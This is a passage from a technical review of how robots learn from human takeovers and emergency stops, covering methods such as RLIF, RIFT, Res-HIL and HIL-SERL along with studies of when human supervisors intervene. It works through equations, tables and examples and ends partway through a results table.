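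Luo and colleagues show that learning from the intervention penalty needs at most the same order of magnitude of samples as learning from the true reward.

### RLIF in simulation and on a real arm

In a simple test on a 6-by-6 grid, the robot had to follow a specific route from corner to corner. After 20 rounds of five attempts each, its policy matched the best possible policy along the route. The learned values differed from the true ones but ranked the actions along the route correctly.

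Luo and colleagues then used three standard simulated tasks: a robotic hand that rotates a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They trained experts of different quality to supply the takeovers, and used a separate value function to decide when to intervene. The table gives success rates for the pen, and scores for the other tasks on a scale where a good reference policy gets 100.

| Task and expert's own level | RLIF, value-based interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
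|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Walker, about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Hopper, about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| Hopper, about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

RLIF with value-based interventions did well even when the expert could hardly walk or hop, while the expert's skill mostly limited the imitation methods. But with the strongest walking expert, HG-DAgger with random interventions scored 112.7, slightly more than RLIF.

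These results depend on an excellent judge of the robot's performance. When Luo and colleagues replaced the value function that judged the walker with one trained on data from an expert at the 10% level, RLIF's score with the weakest expert fell from 102.9 to 33.6. RLIF doesn't need a programmed reward, but it does need someone who can recognize good performance at every step.

RLIF averaged 90.9 on the hopper even when interventions came at random times, which carry no information about the task. Its replay buffer started with 50 attempts from a data set of expert performances, all with a reward of 0, and only the robot's own actions ever received a penalty. The critic probably learned to prefer states that resembled the expert's, regardless of when the interventions happened.

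A person supervised a real robot arm on two tasks and took control by touching a 3D mouse. One task was to insert a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and the other was to unfold a cloth by hooking and pulling it. The arm used camera images and started with five imperfect demonstrations of each task.

The peg policy succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets. The cloth policy succeeded in 95% of trials after seven rounds. A perfect record in 20 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. These results show that real interventions can be informative enough for RLIF, at least when an expert user steps in whenever the robot seems to be performing poorly.

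### Policies that nobody interrupts

Many supervisors intervene more selectively. In the first version of *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, Pronovost and colleagues describe three failing robots. One is about to hit a wall, one has taken a wrong but harmless path, and one is stuck close to states that the expert also visits. A person might stop only one or two of them. If the person in our room presses the button only before collisions, the robot can avoid every stop by moving around the kitchen or never leaving its starting position.

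Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the person stops the robot when it takes action a in state s. The intervention rate of a policy is then

I(π) = Σ d^π(s, a) · φ(s, a), summed over all states and actions

where d^π is the state-action visitation from the first section. If the robot spends 4% of its discounted time driving fast towards the table, the person stops it there half the time, and they never stop it anywhere else, the rate is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

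This formula is linear in the visitation. If the robot tosses a coin before each attempt to choose between two policies, its visitation is the average of theirs, and so is its intervention rate. For a task with finitely many states and actions, the achievable visitation distributions form a solid with flat sides. The intervention rate is therefore lowest at a corner, along an edge or over a whole face of this solid. Pronovost and colleagues call the set of lowest points the minimal-intervention face.

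All the policies on this face are equally good at avoiding interventions. They may differ greatly in how well they do the task, and Pronovost and colleagues use that difference to measure how informative the interventions are:

spread = max ⟨d, r\*⟩ − min ⟨d, r\*⟩, over all d on the face

Here r\* is the true reward and ⟨d, r\*⟩ is its average under the visitation distribution d. Dividing this average by 1 − γ gives the ordinary value. **A small spread means that the interventions are informative.**

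Suppose reaching the door earns 1 and the fastest route takes 50 steps. With a discount of 0.99, that route is worth 0.61 and waiting on the mark is worth 0. If the person intervenes only to prevent collisions, policies that avoid intervention can therefore differ in value by as much as 0.61. If the person also stops the robot for wasting time, so that the slowest uninterrupted route takes 60 steps, those policies differ by at most about 0.06.

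Supervisors who also step in when progress stalls, as Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants did, leave a smaller spread than those who intervene only to prevent crashes.

### The decision problem that remains

If at least one policy avoids interventions entirely, Pronovost and colleagues keep only the states that such policies visit and the actions those policies take there. This removes the actions that the person stops, but also some that the person hasn't reacted to yet, such as accelerating so hard towards the table that a stop may become unavoidable.

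They prove that a policy avoids every intervention exactly when it uses only the remaining actions. The minimal-intervention face therefore contains all the policies of a smaller decision problem, which is much like the altered task that a support set creates but has no reward left in it. Every policy in the smaller problem has a penalty of zero, so the interventions can't help the robot choose among them.

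No general rule can make the choice correctly for every task either. Suppose a rule always picks the same distribution from a face that contains at least one other. The two distributions must differ in how often they visit some state-action pair. Suppose also that the true reward is 0 everywhere except at that pair, where it is 1 if the other distribution visits the pair more often and −1 if it visits the pair less often. The rule has then picked the worse of the two, so the robot needs another source of information about the task.

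### RIFT: staying close to the prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues take this information from the prior policy π₀. Their method is Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It penalises stops and also penalises the robot for departing from its earlier behaviour. The robot maximises

E Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ) ) ]

where KL measures how far the new action probabilities are from the prior's, and ω sets the weight of this term. By definition, KL is the average of log π(a | s) − log π₀(a | s) over the actions that the new policy chooses. The average of −log π(a | s) is the policy's entropy H, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Substituting this gives

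E Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) + ω · log π₀(aₜ | sₜ) + ω · H( π(· | sₜ) ) ]

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an entropy bonus. The robot loses reward when the person stops it and when it takes actions that are unlikely under the prior.

As ω shrinks towards zero, avoiding stops increasingly outweighs the other two terms, so the policy moves to the minimal-intervention face. The first term is zero everywhere on that face, and ω multiplies the other two equally, so the robot there maximises the sum of log π₀ and entropy. In effect, the prior supplies the reward that was missing from the smaller decision problem. If the prior is uniform over actions, log π₀ is constant and only the entropy bonus is left.

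For any positive ω, the best RIFT policy has a lower intervention rate than the prior, unless the prior already has the lowest achievable rate. A small departure from the prior adds very little KL penalty, because the slope of KL is zero at the prior, but it can lower the intervention rate in direct proportion to its size. However, fewer interventions don't always mean more reward.

Pronovost and colleagues also ask when a small update brings the robot closer to the expert. To a first approximation, it does so if

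Σ φ(s, a) · [ d^π(s, a) − d^E(s, a) ] > 0

where d^E is the expert's visitation. The left-hand side is the robot's intervention rate minus the rate the expert would have under the same supervisor, so the condition only requires that the person would stop the robot more often than the expert. Interventions at random fail it, and someone who always intervened just before the robot finished the task would push it in the wrong direction.

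### A single decision worked through

Suppose a spacecraft has one decision to make. Its prior policy lands with a probability of 0.3, hovers with 0.1 and crashes with 0.6. The supervisor stops only crashes, so φ is 1 for crashing and 0 for the other two actions. For a single decision, the RIFT objective has an exact solution:

π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a) / ω)

With ω = 1, the weight of crashing falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22, while the other weights stay at 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the second row of the table.

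| Policy | Land | Hover | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| RIFT, ω = 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| RIFT, ω = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| RIFT, as ω approaches 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus without the prior, as its weight approaches 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The interventions rule out crashing but do not favor landing over hovering. The prior made landing three times as likely as hovering, and RIFT keeps that ratio. With an entropy bonus instead of the prior, the spacecraft lands and hovers equally often. With neither, every mix of landing and hovering is equally good, including always hovering.

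The advantage depends on the prior's preferences among the permitted actions. If the prior had given hovering a probability of 0.3 and landing 0.1, RIFT would land only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for the policy without a prior. If the supervisor also prevented hovering, both methods would always land.

Pronovost and colleagues try to express this dependence as a general bound. If log π₀ differs from the true reward by at most ε for every remaining state and action, the loss in average reward per step is at most 2ε + log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. This bound is too loose to be of much use. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step on average, and log|A| exceeds 1 with just three actions. If the comparison is with a policy that also earns an entropy bonus, the bound is 2ε.

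### Tests with simulated supervisors

Pronovost and colleagues used a simulated supervisor instead of human subjects to control exactly when interventions happened. They first trained an optimal policy on the true reward. The simulated supervisor pressed the emergency stop whenever the robot's action was worse than the optimal one by more than a set amount. In Lunar Lander they set this tolerance to 1, 3 or 5, and a larger tolerance made the stops less informative. They produced the prior policies by cloning demonstrations from the same optimal policy, with varying success.

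Pronovost and colleagues used RIFT with ω = 0 as the comparison method and treated it as RLIF. It received only emergency stops, whereas the replay buffers of Luo and colleagues' robots also contained demonstrations and corrections. The experiments therefore compare the two objectives, and the original RLIF method might have done better.

RIFT consistently outperformed this baseline in Lunar Lander, Half Cheetah and Bipedal Walker. The gap was widest with uninformative stops and a good prior, which matches the theory. In Half Cheetah, the baseline policy bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's policy ran more efficiently.

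Simpler stopping rules for Lunar Lander produced the failure from the worked example. One rule stopped the craft when it came down too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid these stops, but the baseline did so by staying away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. Another rule depended only on sideways movement, and RIFT sometimes crashed under it because no stop had ever penalised crashing.

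The researchers also made the rules so strict that they would have stopped the expert's own landings. RIFT then found ways to land that neither the expert nor the prior had used, such as descending very slowly and circling back for another approach when one failed.

In another set of tests, stops came late or at the wrong times. The first table shows success rates when each stop arrived a fixed number of steps after the mistake, or at the end of the attempt if that came sooner.

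| Delay in steps | Baseline | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

A late stop penalises the wrong action, but it still happens only in attempts where something went wrong. This may be enough for RIFT, because the prior already contains most of what the robot has to do.

The second table shows the effect of noise. A missed stop is one the supervisor should have made but didn't, and its percentage is the chance of missing it at each step. A false stop interrupts acceptable behaviour, and its percentage is the chance of at least one in a successful attempt of typical length.

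| Noise | Baseline | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99% |
| Missed stops, 90% | 45% | 99% |
| Missed stops, 99% | 20% | 95% |
| False stops, 90% | 67% | 91% |
| False stops, 95% | 38% | 85% |
| False stops, 99% | 59% | 61% |

Missed stops only weaken the signal. If the supervisor misses 90% of them, the average penalty is 0.1 instead of 1. False stops do more damage because they end the attempt, so the robot never sees what would have come next. The baseline's results vary between runs, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points, so its differences from row to row mean little.

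In the counterexample, Pronovost and colleagues tested whether the prior has to add information of its own by training one from scratch using only the intervention penalty. It succeeded in nearly half its attempts, but RIFT could hardly improve it at any setting of ω. Such a prior contains no information about the task beyond what the stops already provide. The cloned priors in the other experiments were unusually well suited to RIFT because they came from the same optimal policy used to decide when to stop the robot. A prior trained on different people's demonstrations, or for a slightly different task, might conflict with the supervisor more often.

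### Practical details of RIFT

RIFT worked well for values of ω across one or two orders of magnitude, so ω doesn't need precise tuning. The best value was smaller when the interventions were more informative. Two other implementation choices mattered more.

The first concerns the critic's target for a stopped action. Ainsworth and colleagues treat a stop as the end of all future reward, which would make this target −1. RIFT uses −1 + γV(s′), as if the robot could have continued from the next state s′. When Pronovost and colleagues treated each stop as the end of future reward, the robot learned to avoid stops even without the explicit penalty. It ignored the prior, and its success rate collapsed.

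They also had to simplify the prior. The original action probabilities tended to push the policy towards extreme commands, such as full thrust, so they replaced them with a narrow bell curve around the prior's preferred action. With their usual settings, the penalty for departing from the prior becomes roughly

0.2 · ‖a − a₀‖²

where a₀ is the action the prior prefers. Changing one command by 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, then costs 0.002 per step, so a single stop costs as much as 500 steps with a change of this size. This makes training more stable, but it discards the prior's uncertainty. A prior that is nearly undecided between two actions has the same influence as one that is sure.

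### Adding a task reward again

Another way to rule out hovering is to reward success. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, do this and use the timing of interventions only as a hint. Their robot keeps its prior policy frozen and learns a second policy, the residual, which adds a correction to each action:

a = a_base + a_res

The residual a_res starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the prior's behaviour. A small penalty on the size of a_res discourages large departures from that behaviour, which is similar to how RIFT uses the prior.

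The robot receives 10 for completing the task and −2 for failing. The operator takes over when the robot's motion is likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from which it can't recover. The robot's last three actions before the takeover then lose a little reward:

r̃ₜ₋ᵢ = rₜ₋ᵢ − 0.05 · 0.6ⁱ, for i = 0, 1, 2

The penalties for the last three actions before a takeover are 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, in that order. At seven actions per second, these actions span less than half a second. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, so the total penalty is at most 0.196, or about 2% of the reward for success. A robot that avoided interventions by doing nothing would miss a reward much larger than the penalties it avoided.

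The person's actions also train the residual directly. When the person commands a_human, training moves the residual towards a_human − a_base. This assumes that the corrections are worth copying, an assumption that RLIF was meant to avoid.

Iavorskaia and colleagues tested Res-HIL on a real robot arm with five tasks. The robot inserted a peg from easy and hard starting positions, fitted a lid into a vent, and routed a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in, using either two or three cameras. The prior came from 20 demonstrations. One comparison method, HIL-SERL, also uses a task reward and human corrections but trains the whole policy. The table gives final success rates, averaged over three training runs with 50 test positions each.

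| Task | Prior, 20 demonstrations | Imitation, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

The prior mattered most in the cable tasks, which HIL-SERL never solved in the 45 minutes allowed. On the easier tasks, Res-HIL mainly learned faster. With the vent lid, HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening instead of inserting one edge first. This could have damaged the parts, but HIL-SERL would have scored 100% if those attempts had counted as successes. A task reward, like interventions, can leave out something the person cares about.

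The comparison with 100 demonstrations looks less one-sided when the person's time is counted. Collecting 100 cable demonstrations took about an hour. At that pace, collecting 20 would take 12 minutes, and Res-HIL's supervised training then added up to 45 minutes. However, after ten minutes of training, Res-HIL had already matched the 92% that the policy trained on 100 demonstrations reached on the three-camera cable task.

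On the easy peg task, the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. The full version reached 100% in eight minutes. Without the penalty before takeovers, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without direct training on the person's corrections, it reached only 20%. Learning from when the person took over sped up training, but on this task the robot depended much more on learning from what the person did next.

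## When people actually intervene

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that people intervene at the edge of the region they believe to be safe, which depends on how they think the robot moves. This is a weaker assumption than that people always intervene at the edge of a region that is actually safe. If they did, a robot could map that region from the places where they took over.

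Suppose a robot is moving toward a table and can stop within 20 cm, but the person supervising it thinks it needs 60 cm. The person will take over when the robot is 60 cm away, although it would have avoided the table. McPherson and colleagues call this a false positive. To estimate the region the person considers safe, they compute several candidates, each based on a different assumption about how sharply the robot can turn, and pick the one that best explains where the person intervened. In a user study, robots that stayed inside the estimated region caused significantly fewer false positives than robots with an ordinary safety controller (p = 0.0328).

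This method treats variation in reaction time as random scatter around the boundary. But if someone always intervenes half a second late, the average shifts and the estimated region is too large. The method also assumes that people intervene only to prevent collisions, whereas later studies suggest they often react to a lack of progress.

### Three models of the decision

Luo and colleagues simulate a person who reacts to a single bad action. The simulated person compares the robot's current action with a better one and is likely to take over if the difference in value exceeds a tolerance δ.

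In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık also compare values, but they assume that people must decide before seeing the robot's next move and that taking over costs effort. If the person would choose action a, they intervene with probability

Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

Here E is an average over the actions a′ that the person expects from the robot, and c measures the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. Statisticians call this a probit model. Suppose the person values their own action at 2 and expects the robot's to be worth 0.5 on average. With c = 1, they take over with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. If a clumsy joystick raises c to 2, the probability falls to 31%.

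USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, illustrates the model with a robot moving quickly towards a glass on a countertop. Most people would step in if the glass were full of water, but fewer would if it were empty, because less could go wrong.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also use the model to train a policy. They assume the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). The difference between two Q-values then equals the difference between the actions' log-probabilities, so the method doesn't need the Q-values themselves. One neural network learns the person's policy and another learns what the person expects of the robot. Both train on steps with and without takeovers, and the first network becomes the robot's new policy.

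Teegavarapu and colleagues' model looks back over the last k steps. It uses V\*, the value of each state under a well-trained reference policy, and sets the probability of an intervention to

α if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

β otherwise

where α is larger than β, and δ is now a threshold for progress.

The models differ most clearly when the robot stands still. Suppose it stops 50 steps from the door, where V\* is 0.61 with a discount of 0.99. Wasting one step loses only 0.006 in value. A person in Luo and colleagues' model takes over if their tolerance is smaller than that, but with a tolerance of 0.2 they would interrupt only by accident. In the probit model, the hundredth idle step is no more likely to trigger a takeover than the first. In the progress model, the accumulated delay can trigger one. Over nine steps, a moving robot would have gained about 0.06 in value, so with δ = 0.03 an idle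 one falls short.

### The Q-OIL human study

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated arm while it learned. The participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. Each person supervised three tasks, and the 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions.

To measure value, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, with a reward only for success, and used its value functions to score every recorded state and action. Because only success is rewarded, V\* is roughly 0.99ᵈ, where d is the number of steps the reference policy would need to finish. A drop from 0.61 to 0.55 therefore means the arm is about ten steps further from finishing.

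The quality of the arm's current action, measured as its Q-value divided by that of the best available action, was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments. Recent progress distinguished takeovers better. They tended to follow plateaus or drops in V\*, and progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and task.

The corrections were only somewhat better than the robot's own actions. The human action had a higher Q-value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. After a typical correcting action, the reference policy would have needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action. For actions in full demonstrations, the figure was 1.91 times. About 30% of takeovers left the arm further from finishing than before. Some of this may reflect a difference in strategy, since a person might grasp an object from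 the left when the reference policy would grasp it from the right.

The instructions may have contributed to the main finding, because the researchers had asked participants to intervene when the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. The arm was also simulated, so it couldn't injure anyone or break anything.

### Predicting takeovers and ranking algorithms

Teegavarapu and colleagues then tested how well three models predicted takeovers. In the table, precision is the percentage of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the percentage of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

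| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress model did best, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. The researchers describe both the tuning data and the test data as held out, so it isn't clear how much the two overlap.

The tuned model also describes sudden setbacks better than stalls, even though plateaus preceded takeovers in the recordings too. The researchers tried every window up to 32 steps and a range of thresholds, and the best combination was k = 9 and δ = −0.158. If values run from 0 to 1, a negative threshold means that a plateau is not enough to predict a takeover. From 50 steps away, V\* would have to fall from 0.61 to about 0.45 within nine actions, equivalent to adding 30 steps to the task. Hesitating wouldn't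 lower V\* that much, though dropping an object might.

A model that predicts individual takeovers poorly may still be good enough for comparing learning algorithms. Four people supervised six algorithms on two of the simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors based on each of the three models. To measure how well the rankings agreed, they used Spearman's correlation

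ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between algorithm i's two ranks and n is the number of algorithms. With six algorithms, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, so ρ was 1, while the other two agreed with it less well. The single-action model, for instance, favoured HG-DAgger.

A random ordering of six algorithms would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly. However, two of the six were versions of Q-OIL, which the researchers had designed around the same findings. The match also covers only the order of the algorithms, on simulated tasks from the same collection that supplied the tuning data. The comparison did not include the probit model.

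### Evidence from physical robots

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their probit model on a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a tightly fitting hole. Its initial policy couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods they compared with MILE improved little. MILE also did best or tied for best in four simulated tasks, but in those the simulated person intervened according to MILE's own formula.

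Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the arm. The participants controlled it 30 to 40% of the time, so a rule that always predicts no intervention would be right 60 to 70% of the time. The probit model predicted interventions better than this rule, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current state, although people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. The model also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do.

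Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people. The participants watched a real robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and pushed it by hand when they thought it was going wrong. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the time of the first correction from seven features of the arm's motion. This network did better than the same kind of network using only path efficiency.

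Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that people react to the history of a motion as well as to its current state, but both networks received the whole sequence, so the comparison shows only that several features matter. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved predictions except when the data included the very latest corrections. This doesn't fit easily with the progress model, although distance at one moment differs from progress over several steps.

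They also used timing to infer where the person wanted the shape to go. For each possible goal g, they estimated how likely a correction at that moment would be if g were the true goal. They combined this with where the person grasped the arm and the direction of the first push:

P(g) ∝ P(time | g)^0.8 · P(grasp and push | g)^0.2

If the arm is heading straight for the red hole and someone grabs it early, red is probably not the goal. Timing made estimates of the goal more accurate, but it made them less accurate when the researchers included corrections from the very end of the motion. Timing did not improve the estimates once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm close to the right hole.

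### How supervisors differ

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants could intervene once per recording by setting a new destination for the robot. Novices intervened earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. The tunnel affected timing more than the person's expertise did. Only five participants were highly experienced, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

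The novices said they looked for a robot that had stalled, was close to an obstacle or was revisiting places it had already explored. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people who supervised a robot while also classifying objects similarly relied on the robot stopping, slowing down or revisiting explored areas. They also found it hard to divide their attention between the two jobs, so some of their delays may have been unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

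People also adjust to how good the robot is. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same shape-sorting task with 60 people, who each watched 64 placements. Half of them supervised a robot that was on course to succeed in 25% of its placements, and the other half supervised one that was on course to succeed in 75%. People were less likely to overlook the better robot's mistakes, contrary to the researchers' expectation that they would trust it more.

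| Robot | Failures left uncorrected | Successes corrected needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for success 25% of the time | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Heading for success 75% of the time | 2.8% | 9.8% |

When movements were direct or easy to read, people also corrected the better robot earlier, with about 15% of the motion left, compared with less than 5% for the poorer robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The study did not measure fatigue directly, but participants missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what fatigue would produce.

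### Late interventions

Suppose our robot takes ten actions per second. During steps 31 to 40 it drives towards the table. The person sees the problem at step 40 but needs one second to take hold of the joystick, so the takeover starts after step 50. By then, the robot has begun to turn away by itself. The table below shows how three possible rules would assign blame.

| Rule | Steps 31–40, towards the table | Steps 41–50, turning away |
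|---|---|---|
| Blame the last ten actions | Good enough | Bad |
| Blame the last 20 actions | Bad | Bad |
| Ignore the last ten and blame the ten before | Bad | No label |

The first rule gets everything backwards, so the robot learns to drive at the table. Ignoring the last ten actions works here only because the delay is exactly one second. If the person had reacted in half a second, the takeover would have started after step 45, and the same rule would have marked steps 26 to 35 as bad, though half of them were harmless.

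RLIF doesn't use a fixed window, but it still penalizes the last actions before a takeover the most, so learning from a single attempt can be misleading. To learn that turning away was the right response, the critic needs other attempts in which the robot turns away and nobody takes over.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured how delayed interventions affect HG-DAgger, using a simulated humanoid and a programmed supervisor. With equal amounts of expert data, the average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. HG-DAgger doesn't label the actions before an intervention as bad, so wrong labels can't explain the decline. Reward probably fell because late corrections show how to get out of serious trouble but not how to correct a small error before it grows.

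Methods that treat the robot's actions before a takeover as bad can perform worse than methods that don't. In a driving game with human supervisors, EIL's car crashed or left the road in every highway run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. Labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad also worked poorly, probably because many of them were fine. In two other driving tasks, though, EIL's car crashed slightly less often than HG-DAgger's.

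Zhu and colleagues propose asking supervisors afterwards how late they intervened, on a four-level scale ranging from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that they could no longer prevent. Their algorithm then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. If the supervisor was at least as tolerant during a stretch that ended in a takeover as during one that didn't, the stretch with the takeover should have the higher total cost. Over many comparisons, the algorithm can learn to assign higher costs to the actions that tend to lead to takeovers, without anyone having to identify which actions caused them.

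With this method, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of highway runs. The figure rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the supervisors' own answers with the level of delay the supervisors had been asked to aim for. The researchers also raised that target as the car improved, assuming that people become more patient with a better robot. Wang and colleagues found that people were less patient with the better robot, but each participant saw only one robot, so neither study settles how a supervisor's standards change during training.

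### Needless interventions

A needless intervention marks acceptable behaviour as bad. If the person keeps taking over when the robot is 60 cm from the table, EIL may learn to avoid a strip of floor that the robot could have used. McPherson and colleagues accept this restriction and keep the robot inside the region the person considers safe, so that the person doesn't have to watch for dangers that don't exist.

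Wang and colleagues argue that needless corrections do less harm than missed ones, because a needless correction still shows a correct way to do the task. The argument is reasonable if the robot learns by imitating corrections, but it doesn't hold for emergency stops, since false stops did more damage than missed ones in Pronovost and colleagues' simulations.

The robot's competence also affects how reliably an intervention indicates a mistake. With the poorer robot in the shape-sorting study, nearly every correction followed a mistake. The better robot would have succeeded in 48 of each person's 64 placements, but people corrected about five of these. They also corrected nearly all of the 16 that would have failed, so by these figures almost a quarter of the corrections were unnecessary.

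### Silence in a dangerous state

The same figures show how often placements failed when nobody intervened. The poorer robot was heading for failure in 48 of 64 placements. People missed about five of these and left almost all of the 16 good placements alone, so about a quarter of the uninterrupted placements were failures. For the better robot, the figure was about 1%.

Wang and colleagues report the opposite pattern. Failures made up 4.1% of uninterrupted placements for the poorer robot and 7.1% for the better one, so they advise against treating a lack of intervention as approval when a robot is competent. But these percentages don't fit the rates of missed and needless corrections they also report. If those rates are right, a lack of intervention is least reliable as a sign of approval when the robot fails often, as it usually does early in training.

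When taking over is difficult, a lack of intervention is also weaker evidence that the robot is acting well. Suppose the person's action would be better than the robot's by 1 on the probit model's scale. The person would let the robot continue 16% of the time if taking over required no effort, but 84% of the time if the effort counted as 2 on that scale.

People who look for stalled progress may also miss a robot that is moving quickly into danger, because it seems to be doing well. These studies can't show whether supervisors would notice a real hazard sooner, since most of the failures in them were misplaced objects, stuck robots and simulated crashes.

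If a robot can detect its own crashes, its training doesn't have to count the lack of intervention before a crash as approval. Zhu and colleagues let their car drive without a supervisor in some runs and automatically gave every crash the most serious label. Adding these runs to the training data reduced the share of highway runs ending in a crash or off the road from 50% to 34%.

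## Using corrections to steer exploration toward high-value states

Even a late or clumsy takeover can help a robot learn, because it changes where the robot goes next. Suppose our robot has to make six correct turns to reach the door, and its untrained policy gets each turn right half the time. Alone, it reaches the door in one attempt out of 64. If a person steers it through the first four turns and then lets go, it succeeds in one attempt out of four. The robot now collects a reward it would otherwise rarely see, and the critic can start learning which way to take the last two turns. Once the robot can make those turns, the person can let go one turn earlier.

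A robot can benefit from a person's corrections without imitating them, as long as they bring it to high-value states often enough for it to practise there. But when a person rescues the robot from a mistake and the robot then succeeds, the mistake can look like a good move.

### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

Two of the researchers behind RLIF, Jianlan Luo and Sergey Levine, later combined corrections with a task reward instead of an intervention penalty. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting system, HIL-SERL, which many later researchers use as their main comparison. Training for a new task goes as follows:

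1. The operator moves the arm by remote control and records about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. This takes about five minutes. A classifier trained on the camera images then supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task looks finished and 0 otherwise. It is usually more than 95% accurate, and the operator can add examples where it makes mistakes.
2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
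3. The robot practises, and the operator can take over with a 3D mouse at any moment.
4. The robot's own transitions go into a second buffer. The operator's corrections go into both.
5. RLPD, the algorithm that RLIF also uses, takes half of every training batch from each buffer. The robot receives updated policies while it continues to practise.

Storing corrections in both buffers means the learner trains on them more often. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 transitions and the other holds 20,000, each transition in the smaller buffer is sampled ten times as often as one in the larger. A correction is in both, so it is sampled 11 times as often as one of the robot's own steps. But, as in RLIF, the training objective doesn't reward the policy for resembling the person.

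Operators step in often at first, with long takeovers that show the robot how to finish the task from various positions. Later they make shorter corrections. Luo and colleagues found that policies improved faster when the operator corrected specific errors and otherwise let the robot explore. They also warn against repeatedly driving the robot to success in long takeovers, because this makes the critic overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. The critic probably overestimates because it is trained on many successes from states where the robot would still fail on its own.

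### HIL-SERL's results

The experiments covered seven kinds of task, and the researchers split some of these into parts with separate policies. Every HIL-SERL policy in the table succeeded in all 100 of its test trials, which is good evidence that its true success rate was at least 97% under the test conditions. The comparison policies learned by imitation. Most used HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar amount of intervention as HIL-SERL, while those for whipping and flipping learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

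| Task | HIL-SERL training | Imitation success | Imitation time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
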